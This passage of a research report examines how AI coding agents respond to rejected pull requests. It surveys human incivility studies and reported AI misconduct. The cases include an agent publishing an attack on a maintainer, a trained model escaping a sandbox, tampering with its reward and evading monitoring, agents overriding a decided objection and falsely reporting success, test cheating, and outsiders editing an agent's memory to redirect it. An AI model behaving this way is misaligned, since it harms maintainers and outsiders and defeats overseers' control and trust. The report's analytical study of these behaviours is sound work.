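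| Ferreira and colleagues | Emails about rejected Linux patches | 7.25% uncivil |
| Egelman and colleagues | Code reviews at Google, rated by the code's author | 2% with interpersonal conflict |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. A detector that looks for swear words will flag friendly swearing. Ferreira and colleagues classed impatience, irony and bitter frustration as uncivil, so they counted a maintainer's complaint about a patch "corrupted by your email client". Outsiders can also misjudge tone. At a Linux conference, the team showed participants an email that two sentiment-analysis tools had rated negative, and half the participants considered it civil. The recipient, who was in the audience, explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years.

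### When the reviewer is rude

Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails in the Linux sample. The most common trigger was a solution they thought wouldn't work, followed by breaches of the project's conventions and poor code. Contributors' uncivil emails were mostly about the maintainer's feedback, the project's procedures or a misunderstanding. A few were about the refusal itself, including a complaint to a maintainer who had "rejected 146 useful update suggestions so easily".

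Ferreira and colleagues also recorded how developers responded to the 86 uncivil emails from maintainers, which gives the closest human equivalent to the agent cases. Developers stopped replying or abandoned the patch 24 times, accepted the criticism and made the changes 19 times, and continued with a civil discussion or a technical explanation 27 times. They were uncivil in return in only 10 cases (12%). The matplotlib maintainer, by contrast, closed the agent's pull request civilly and gave a reason, so the agent had much less provocation than these developers.

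The Linux figures may make people look more accepting than they are. A contributor who wants to work on the kernel again has good reason not to insult the person who decides on patches. The researchers also looked only at the next email in the thread. In interviews with 14 Google programmers, Egelman and colleagues heard that some felt shock or guilt after aggressive reviews, and some asked colleagues for advice. Some later avoided the reviewer altogether. None of this would be visible in the review itself. Google is an imperfect comparison, though, because its programmers eventually merge almost all the code they send for review.

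Project members are sometimes hostile on GitHub too. Miller and colleagues examined 100 toxic issues and found that project members wrote the first toxic comment in 19 of them, usually in answer to a demand or complaint. Rahman and colleagues looked at the 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten toxic conversations. Fifteen were project administrators, and all 16 had written toxic comments. One administrator closed a pull request with the words "I don't enjoy being a guinea pig". Researchers therefore can't assume that the contributor is the hostile party. But the second study doesn't show that administrators are worse than contributors, because very active people will appear in many toxic threads even if they are no ruder than anyone else.

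### How conversations go wrong

Open hostility usually follows milder signs of trouble. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) compared 159 GitHub threads that gradually turned toxic with 207 that did not. In each toxic thread, it marked the derailment point, the comment at which a productive discussion turned negative. The first toxic comment came a median of three comments after the first derailment point. In 64% of the threads it came within 24 hours, but in a quarter it took more than a week.

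The derailing comments were rarely abusive. Of those the researchers labeled for tone, 43% showed bitter frustration, 23% showed impatience and only 6% contained an insult. Derailing comments were more likely than ordinary ones to use "you" to address someone (61% against 44%), and they contained more questions beginning with words like "why" and "how". The main triggers were trouble using the software, technical disagreements and misunderstandings, so many of these quarrels probably began with something other than a refusal.

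Imran and colleagues then tested whether a language model could forecast toxicity from earlier comments in a thread. Their best set-up caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads and raised 8 false alarms among the other 207. But almost half of the test threads were toxic, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 on GitHub. At the same error rates, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 66 correct warnings and 380 false ones, so about one warning in seven would be correct.

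### What hostility costs maintainers

Researchers have measured some of the extra work that hostility causes, but the evidence that it burns maintainers out comes almost entirely from maintainers' own accounts. *What you need to know about burnout in open source communities* quotes the International Classification of Diseases, which defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that a person has not managed successfully. Researchers would need to follow maintainers over time to show that hostility contributes to burnout.

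Miller and colleagues' study of 100 toxic issues shows that hostility creates work for maintainers. Of these issues, 55 contained insults, 25 were entitled (the writer made demands as if the project owed them a service), and 21 were arrogant, with some falling into more than one category. Maintainers nearly always responded, even if only by closing or locking the issue. In 58 cases, they or others tried to discuss the complaint, which led to a constructive conversation in 32 and more toxicity in 19. Miller and colleagues say their method could not reliably measure the harm to the people involved.

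Other measured effects are difficult to interpret. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) reports that projects resolved only about a third of the bug reports whose discussions contained vulgarity, insults, entitlement or frustration. Abuse may discourage maintainers from fixing a bug, but people also get angry when bugs go unfixed. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) estimates that pushback, its term for unnecessary conflict in review, takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at Google. Those are paid hours at a very large employer, and nobody has made a similar estimate for volunteers.

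Hostility may be hardest on small projects, because a lone maintainer has nobody to hand an abusive thread to. Rahman and colleagues identified 21 repositories with little activity and a high share of toxic conversations. These had a median of one administrator, compared with 23 in busy repositories with little toxicity. This doesn't prove that small teams attract abuse, since a few bad threads can push up the percentage in a quiet project.

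Many more developers report encountering hostility than the 0.76% figure might suggest. In a 2024 GitHub survey cited by Imran and colleagues, 64% of developers had experienced or witnessed a negative interaction, and 21% reported that such interactions had led them to stop contributing. These figures are compatible with a low rate per conversation, because an active developer sees many conversations and one hostile thread can have many witnesses. The survey covers developers in general, not only maintainers, and "stop contributing" could mean leaving one project or giving up open source entirely.

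People who quit give more specific accounts. Miller and colleagues recount that four senior members of the Perl community stepped down over community problems, and one blamed a "chain of continuous bullying and hostility". Such accounts don't cover people who left quietly, and the people who wrote them may have had several reasons for leaving.

Maintainers also describe stress that doesn't involve abuse. A psychologist writing for Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers, describes a typical case in which a hobby becomes an unpaid second job, companies use the software without thanks, and then a pull request arrives from someone who "threw AI at" the problem without understanding the code. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* calls for money and working time from companies, as well as better manners from users. If workload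 and lack of pay are the main causes of burnout, even a courteous agent could make it worse.

### Why 0.76% is the wrong yardstick for agents

Only a handful of agents are known to have attacked anyone, and those attacks were extreme, but neither fact shows whether agents behave better or worse than people. The 0.76% comes from a systematic search of a defined set of conversations, whereas the agent cases are only the ones that somebody publicised, out of an unknown number of refusals.

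A GitHub conversation counted as toxic may contain just one sarcastic remark from either side, while the matplotlib agent published a whole essay against a maintainer on a blog that a search of GitHub threads would not cover. The GitHub figure also reflects the habits of about 100,000 participants, whereas a single operator's instructions can shape every reply an agent sends.

A fair comparison would apply one definition of hostility to agents' and people's replies to refusals by the same projects, and count maintainers' comments separately. The sample wouldn't need to be enormous for a rate as high as 1.19%. By the 3/n rule explained earlier, about 250 independent refusals of agents' contributions with no hostile reply would put the agents' rate below that figure.

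### Where agents differ from people

Even if agents and people were hostile equally often, agents could do more damage. Writing an angry essay takes a person time, during which they may cool down or decide not to bother. The matplotlib agent published its attack within hours. Of the 100 toxic issues in Miller and colleagues' sample, only six were about the writer's past dealings with the project. An agent with a search tool can look up someone's history with almost no effort from its operator. An angry person can use the same tool, so anyone with access to a model has the same speed advantage.

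Agents' persistence seems to vary more than people's. Many agents never reply because their session has ended, while the agent in the July test kept going for 34 hours. People fall somewhere in between. When maintainers in Miller and colleagues' sample locked a discussion, its author seldom opened another issue to continue the argument.

People also have more to lose than agents do. Only 13 of the 100 toxic issues came from new accounts with almost no history. Most came from project members, experienced contributors or people who had reported issues before, who have a reputation in the community and may need its help again. When a maintainer pointed to the project's code of conduct, the toxic commenter usually stopped. Quoting the rules to an agent may change its output, but the agent has no career or friendships in the project to protect. TomWikiAssist used Wikipedia's conduct rules against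 an editor.

A project can put pressure on the operator instead, if it can find them. The matplotlib operator stayed anonymous and could have opened another account at any time. When developers use an agent under their own name, other contributors will hold them responsible for what it writes. An agent's accountability therefore depends more on whether its operator is known than on the technology.

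### Polite replies that never end

Rare insults may do maintainers less harm than a steady stream of courteous machine-written replies. The Linux and DataFusion reviewers who complained about relayed replies objected that they took up time and that nobody on the other side was learning. Raman and colleagues name both the frequency of demands and the aggressive tone of some of them as sources of stress. When Egelman and colleagues asked Google programmers for examples of bad reviews, they received more cases of excessive delay (68) and nitpicking (57) than of confrontational comments (45), although some programmers may have been reluctant to share the nastier ones.

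A hypothetical maintainer who spends five minutes on each of ten pointless machine-written replies a week would spend about 43 hours a year on them. If the same maintainer also took part in 1,000 other conversations a year, about eight would be toxic at a rate of 0.76%. Each of those eight would have to take more than five hours to take up as much time as the machine-written replies.

But counting hours doesn't capture all the harm done by a personal attack. A maintainer can close a tedious thread and forget it, whereas an attack that names them may stay online for years and turn up whenever an employer searches for them. Some people have left projects over hostility, and a project that loses an experienced maintainer could lose far more than 43 hours of work. Tedious threads may also lead to hostility, because a maintainer worn down by polite nonsense is more likely to snap at the next contributor,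 who may be a beginner with a sensible patch.

To settle the question, researchers could ask maintainers to log the time and stress each thread causes them, without telling them which replies a tool has classified as machine-written. They could then follow the maintainers for a year or more to see who cut back or quit. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if it randomly gave some projects a filter that holds back repetitive machine replies, others a filter for abuse, and the rest neither. If burnout scores and departures fell more with the first filter, that would be good evidence that volume matters more than insults. Severe attacks are so rare that even a large experiment might not include one, so it would provide little evidence about the worst cases.

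### Hostility towards AI and its users

People can also be hostile to agents, and some have insulted Devin and TomWikiAssist. However, *More Code, Less Reuse* found less anger in reviews of agents' pull requests than in reviews of people's. An insult aimed at a bot account may reach the developer who started the agent and reads the thread.

There is better evidence of hostility towards people who use language models. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid workers a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in five grids. Some workers could click a button to see a correct answer from a language model. In a second phase, 491 people in the UK each received 40p, which they could keep or spend to destroy the bonuses of workers who had got everything right. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and gained the spender nothing.

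Participants made 13 such decisions. For each one, they were told how many of the five tasks the worker had solved with the model, based on either the worker's actual use or the worker's own report. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed. For workers who had no access to a model, the average was about 10%.

| Tasks solved with the model | Actual use visible | Use reported by the worker |
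|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants differed widely from the average, and the median participant destroyed only 20% of the bonus of a worker who visibly relied on the model for every task. Participants who regularly used language models increased the punishment less steeply. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that participants distrusted workers who claimed not to have used the model, because these workers lost more than workers who visibly hadn't used it. But the difference is small, and those who claimed not to have used the model did not lose significantly more than workers who had no access to one.

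Counting emojis for money is very different from contributing to open source. The workers earned a bonus for effort they had partly avoided, which many people would consider unfair, whereas a maintainer mainly wants code that works and someone to take responsibility for it. The participants also had to give up money to punish someone, while refusing a pull request saves the maintainer time. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that some contributors will hide their use of AI for fear of how others will react.

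Barrak and colleagues found that the same projects merged openly labelled agent work less often than unlabelled agent work. A penalty for AI use could help explain this, but contributors may also check code more carefully before submitting it under their own name. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending maintainers identical patches with and without an AI label, though they would need the maintainers' consent to use their time this way.

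## How does training shape a model's reaction to refusal?

Training very likely affects how a model reacts to refusal, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures this with rejected pull requests. The strongest evidence concerns a related problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, this model attacked outsiders' systems to complete its tasks. Most other accounts of how training leads an agent to fight or accept a refusal are conjecture.

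Developers train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Preference training then pushes it towards answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens the behavior that led to a high score. Some developers also train the model on a written description of how it should behave. The stages overlap, and developers publish little about them, so a particular reply is hard to trace to one stage.

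### Learning from other people's quarrels

Pretraining text almost certainly includes forum quarrels, angry resignation letters and posts that publicly shame a maintainer by name. To predict how such a post continues, a model has to learn how aggrieved contributors write. If a scaffold later gives that model a rejected pull request and the ability to publish a blog, it can write an essay about gatekeeping. The matplotlib agent's attack closely resembled such posts, including its claim that the maintainer was insecure.

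The written record probably also exaggerates how often people fight. Many of the Linux developers who received a rude email about a rejected patch stopped replying, which leaves no text for a model to learn from, while one furious contributor can write thousands of words. A model that imitated the record faithfully could therefore react worse than people typically do.

The idea that models learn to react badly to refusal from grievance posts in their training data is conjecture. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research that found models reproduce some patterns of human judgement, including conformity to a group. But nobody seems to have trained one model with grievance posts and another without them, then rejected both models' code. The major models have presumably all learned from similar text, yet few of their agents are known to have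 attacked anyone. Pretraining may therefore explain how a model can write a hit piece, but it can't explain why one agent wrote one and most others didn't.

### Rewarding agreeable answers

People like it when others agree with them, so preference training can teach a model to tell them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and there is fairly good evidence that preference training contributes to it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, whose 2023 study Vaid cites, found that people's ratings tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. That model is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

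A sycophantic agent won't argue with a refusal, but it can also drop a correct position. Suppose a maintainer closes the proposal for a date-parsing cache because "the cache leaks memory", but it doesn't. The agent has to respond to both the decision and the factual claim. The invented replies below show the four combinations of accepting or disputing each.

| | Keeps to the correct fact | Gives up the correct fact |
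|---|---|---|
| Accepts the decision | "Understood, I'll leave it there. For the record, the leak is in the existing tokenizer." | "You're right, my cache was leaking memory. Sorry!" |
| Contests the decision | "The cache doesn't leak, so please reopen this." | "You're right about the leak. Here is a new pull request that fixes it." |

To accept a rejection gracefully, an agent has to go along with the decision without agreeing to anything false, and only the top-left reply fully does this. The apology beside it is polite and ends the matter, but it leaves a false statement in the project's history, so the next person to look for the leak may waste an afternoon on code that was never merged.

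In training, a model normally learns to please the user, but a maintainer's comment reaches the agent as text fetched by the scaffold. If the operator has asked for a merge, a sycophantic model could side with the operator and keep pressing for it. Preference training could therefore make an agent more or less accommodating towards maintainers, and no experiment seems to have tested which effect is larger.

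Conciliatory language is a poor guide to what a model will do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended and let each decide whether to apologise, in at most 30 words. The copies saw each other's apologies and then chose whether to cooperate. They collected 8,640 records of these games from four models.

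Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take on part of its opponent's penalty. Both sides went on to cooperate after GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected against a cooperating opponent and then offered this compensation, but not when Claude or Mistral made the same offer.

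Each game was a single invented episode between copies of one model, so the results may not carry over to agents dealing with people. They fit the matplotlib case, in which the agent apologised but left its post attacking the maintainer online. Compensating the maintainer would have meant something like deleting the post.

### Rewarding finished tasks

Reinforcement learning can make a model persistent, which is mostly what developers want, because a coding agent that gave up at the first failed test would be of little use. But if the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, the model gets no practice responding to people, who may reject working code for other reasons.

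Anthropic trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then placed the model in simulations that drew on real security incidents from the summer of 2026. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated third-party systems, tampered with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

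The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. However, Anthropic used a high concentration of flawed tasks that it normally tries to filter out, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can have this effect, but not that it usually does. A rejected pull request also differs from a test with a loophole.

A refusal still resembles a training task that cannot be solved without cheating, because neither leaves an honest way to finish. Anthropic reports that environments open to cheating, including impossible tasks of this kind, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A model that has been rewarded only for finding another way has never learned that stopping can be the right answer.

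Habits can also spread from one kind of task to others. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer, apparently because other tasks had. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Rewarding graceful acceptance could similarly produce a model that thanks the maintainer warmly and then opens another pull request.

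The evidence does not support blaming reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic also investigated four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favoured finishing the task contributed to the July 2026 attack, but their evidence is indirect.

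### What one more attempt is worth

A small formula shows why an agent that cares only about finishing will keep trying. The gain from one more attempt is

pV − c − λr

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a merge, c the attempt's cost to the agent and r its cost to the reviewer. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the reviewer's cost counts in the agent's objective. A model doesn't literally work out this sum, but training can make it behave as if it did.

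Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 0.05, V = 1, c = 0.001 and r = 0.2. An attempt is then 200 times as burdensome for the reviewer as for the agent.

| λ | V | Gain from another attempt | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.049 | Persists |
| 0.245 | 1 | 0 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.051 | Stops |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.049 | Persists |

With λ = 0, the agent expects to gain from another attempt as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. If each refusal halves that chance, the agent will make up to six attempts before giving up, with about a 9.5% chance of a merge overall. The expected burden on its reviewers is about 1.12, more than the merge is worth to the agent.

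Teaching a model to take the reviewer's time into account would prevent much of this, but as the last row shows, an agent that does so still persists if the merge is valuable enough. An agent can also raise p by illegitimate means, such as the second account that vouched for the malicious code in July. No choice of λ can make an agent accept refusals reliably. For that, the agent has to respect the reviewer's authority to decide and treat the decision as settled even when another attempt looks worthwhile.

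### Writing the desired conduct down

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The lines it quotes from the constitution forbid sabotaging work and deceiving or manipulating the "principal hierarchy". A principal is someone the model acts for, such as the operator or user, which usually excludes a maintainer who receives an agent's pull request.

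The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution does cover other people. For example, it asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. It also tells Claude to treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information, not commands. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to text that reaches the model through its tools, but it asks the model to avoid harming third parties.

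These rules treat comments as information, not instructions, because anyone can comment on a public pull request, and an agent that obeyed every comment would give its operator's passwords to anyone who asked. But the rules also make "please don't submit this again" only information. The agent has to work out for itself that the project has the right to decide what enters its own code, whoever the agent works for. Neither document appears to have a rule for rejected contributions.

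Loyalty to an operator could make it harder for an agent to accept refusal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether agents stay loyal to their principal when dealing with someone else, such as a buyer haggling over a used car. It compares 13 models on a core set of 36 of its benchmark's 75 items. Nine models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of trials. Three failed in at least 53.6%, mostly by refusing their principal's legitimate requests, and one fell in between.

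This benchmark counts giving in to pressure as a failure. That makes sense when an agent is selling a car, since the buyer has no right to a discount. But a maintainer has the right to reject a contribution, and an agent trained to resist the other party could mistake that refusal for a bargaining tactic. Only one of the benchmark's six categories protects third parties, and it covers only their confidentiality, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent treats outsiders fairly.

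Lynch and colleagues describe a model that was loyal at outsiders' expense. In a simulation, GPT-5.5 worked for a founder who was closing a startup. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When one of them questioned the figure, it drafted a reply that left out a suspicious $35,000 transfer to the founder. In another run, the same model secretly warned investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Simply making a model more or less loyal would fix only one of these faults.

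Training on desired conduct can help. When Anthropic added more alignment training tasks to reinforcement learning, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on. But models don't always act on what they have learned. Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5 and six other models through a simulation of the July attack. All but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in conditions where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The team suggests that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A model that correctly explains what to do when a maintainer closes a pull request may therefore do something else ten hours into a job.

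### When someone overrules the agent

Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025 are the best-known experiments on models that face an unwelcome decision. An agent that handled email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest because, according to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the same tests. The agent was also facing replacement, a much bigger threat than a closed pull request.

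A newer scenario from the same team is closer to an ordinary refusal. The agent works on a fictional project at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead hears the objection twice, overrules it and restricts the agent's posting permissions, saying, "This isn't punitive. The decision is made." The experiment is due to start that night, and the agent has enough access to interfere.

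Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs, 11 times secretly. In one secret run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well, then admitted this when the project lead asked direct questions. The other 11 models hid their interference in 1 of their 220 runs and openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission in another 80. Open interference ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

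Telling the team is much better than deceiving it, but these models still overrode a decision after someone had considered and rejected their objection. By the standard of graceful acceptance, they should have done no more than object or decline to take part.

The rates can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs also included a remark that the situation might be a test. The agent's objection was ethical, so a model might contest this decision and still accept the rejection of a speed-up without complaint.

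### What a "rejected" label changes

Vaid studied how agents respond when they see work accepted or rejected. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Many of the agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each with a label.

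Most of the following results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After they saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% did. Rejection reduced cheating but far from eliminated it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw these cheats still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

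A likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. In some of the experiments, an explanation worked better than a label. When an honest agent posted a team chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule, cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. But a similar note above the honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference.

These agents were reacting to the rejection of somebody else's cheat, whereas a refused contributor has usually submitted honest work of its own. One of Vaid's results is closer to that situation. Among agents that saw six teammates fail with honest code, 14% cheated, compared with none of those whose record was empty. If this holds more widely, a run of refusals could lead some agents to break rules even when every rejected contribution was honest. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty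 test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Are newer models better?

Constantin reports that newer Claude models did better than older ones in Anthropic's replays of the July attack. The same improvement appears in a broader test. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer, and examined why it did not in the other runs.

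| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
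| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might well attack an easier target. A low rate of bad behaviour is more reassuring when the model had a real opportunity and turned it down.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's models got worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra also stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake, so it might act differently in a real system.

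Järviniemi and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement in Claude comes from better alignment and how much from models recognising a test and behaving well in it. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often.

Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public package repository. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, although their rates in the 100 exercises were 1% or less. Anthropic's tests included a task with no permitted solution, which may explain part of the gap. Both sets of results suggest that the newer Claude models have improved, but neither is a reliable estimate of the rate on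 GitHub.

### Testing a model on rejected pull requests

None of these experiments measures what an agent does after a maintainer refuses its honest contribution. Developers may run such tests privately. A public version would take fewer resources than the security exercises, because it needs only a small simulated project, a maintainer and somewhere for the agent to post.

The test would have to mix real refusals with critical reviews that invite another attempt. If every negative comment meant "stop", a model could get a perfect score by abandoning its work at the first criticism, leaving maintainers with half-finished pull requests. Li and Shi found a similar trade-off when their attempts to make agents guard secrets better also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests. Some refusals should rest on a factual mistake, and the test should score separately whether the model accepts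 the decision and whether it keeps to the facts.

Developers who train a model on simulated refusals should score it mainly on what it does over several simulated days after its reply, including whether it resubmits the change or publishes something about the maintainer elsewhere. A grader that read only the reply would reward polite wording, and the model would soon learn to write politely. To test the training, developers could compare the model with a copy that had not received it, using projects and refusals that neither had seen.

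## Which instructions, memory and permissions help an agent stop?

Permissions appear to stop an agent more reliably than written instructions do. An operator usually can't retrain the model, but can choose what the agent reads and remembers, when it runs and where it can post. When researchers told coding agents that a project banned AI contributions and asked them to withdraw their work, the agents mostly kept it. But GitHub's Copilot agent can't continue an argument on a closed pull request, because GitHub doesn't restart it there.

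### How a scaffold prolongs or ends a dispute

Each part of a scaffold can work in either direction.

| Part | How it can prolong a dispute | How it can help end one |
|---|---|---|
| Personality file | Presents disagreement as something to resist | Makes clear that a project decides what it accepts |
| Schedule | Wakes the agent for every new comment | Drops a pull request from the checks once it closes |
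| Memory | Carries a grievance into later sessions, or loses the refusal so that the agent resubmits | Keeps a plain note of the decision |
| Instruction files in the repository | Explain how to finish a change but not when to abandon it | Give the agent the project's rules before it starts |
| Posting tools | Let the agent continue on other sites | Confine it to the pull request |
| Operator approval | Adds little if the operator approves drafts unread | Holds a draft until a person has read it |

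The schedule affects whether an agent can stop, because the model has to process whatever the scaffold delivers. In *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 experiment with OpenClaw agents, a researcher confronted an agent called Ash over a breach of privacy. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute the conversation. An agent that monitors its own pull requests will have the same problem if its scheduled check keeps collecting comments on closed ones.

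Memory can fail in two ways. If the agent keeps no record of a refusal, it may find the same open issue a week later and submit the same fix. But if it records a grievance, it will read it again in later sessions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the current default for an agent's operating rules, includes an instruction to write lessons back into those rules. The matplotlib agent listed "Fight back" among the lessons on its blog. Nobody has established whether it also saved this lesson in its instructions, but an agent that followed the template may well have.

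The same template tells the agent to "keep unfinished objectives open" and to take responsibility for resuming blocked work. This makes sense when a server is down, but the agent can also mistake a refused pull request for blocked work unless another instruction makes clear that a refusal completes the task.

Shambaugh notes that the matplotlib agent used the same GitHub command-line program to submit its code, comment and publish its blog. An operator who wants an agent to submit code but not publish essays therefore has to give it a login that only allows it to submit code. Ash's trouble also began with a public progress report that named six researchers without their consent.

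### From the default personality file to the altered one

OpenClaw's default personality file encourages opinions but also includes warnings about acting in public. In July 2026, the *SOUL.md template* included the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The matplotlib agent's file had no such line, but the default may have been different in February, so the absence doesn't prove that anyone deleted it.

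Many of the altered lines closely match "The Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's guide to the file. OpenClaw invites operators to paste this prompt into a chat so that the agent rewrites its own personality.

| Subject | Default, July 2026 | The Molty prompt | matplotlib agent's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Concise when needed, thorough when it matters." | "Brevity is mandatory." | "Brevity is mandatory." |
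| Bluntness | No equivalent | "Charm over cruelty, but don't sugarcoat." | "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." |
| Swearing | No equivalent | "Swearing is allowed when it lands." | "Swear when it lands." |
| Public actions | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | "Delete every rule that sounds corporate." | No equivalent |
| Holding its ground | No equivalent | No equivalent | "Don't stand down." |

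If the operator used this prompt, the agent would have rewritten the file at a person's request, which would help explain why so much of it reads like AI writing. The prompt says to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. That could also explain the missing warning, since a rule about asking before posting in public could easily appear in one. But the guide's text was written by May 2026, and nobody has shown that the prompt existed in February. Both texts may have drawn on an older one.

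The prompt also lacks the lines that best fit the attack: "Don't stand down", the "programming God" line and the one about free speech. The operator or the agent must have found them elsewhere or made them up. The guide warns that an agent's tone should suit public replies, but it also lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule.

A file that an agent can edit can drift, because each edit affects how the agent interprets the next disagreement and edits the file again. Deletions are especially hard to reverse because nothing reminds the agent of the missing line. Suppose an agent edits its file daily and each edit has a 2% chance of removing a particular safeguard. The safeguard's chance of surviving 60 days is then 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

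Outsiders can also cause drift. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with special instructions and a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted.

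The instruction in the personality file to tell the user about any changes is weak protection, because the agent can ignore or delete it. The operator could instead make the file read-only, or keep earlier versions and approve each change.

In July, OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* told agents to ask before sending emails, publishing posts or doing "anything that leaves the machine". By late November, agents only had to ask before taking public actions their user hadn't requested. The newer *SOUL.md* template, which describes the agent's personality, has a similar exception for requested actions. The matplotlib operator had requested frequent blog posts, so the agent could have treated the attack as already approved under the newer rule, while the older rule would have required it to ask first.

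### What happened in *Agents of Chaos*

The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. They could also rewrite any of their own files, including their operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The team wanted to find vulnerabilities, not measure how common they were, so the results can't be used to estimate failure rates.

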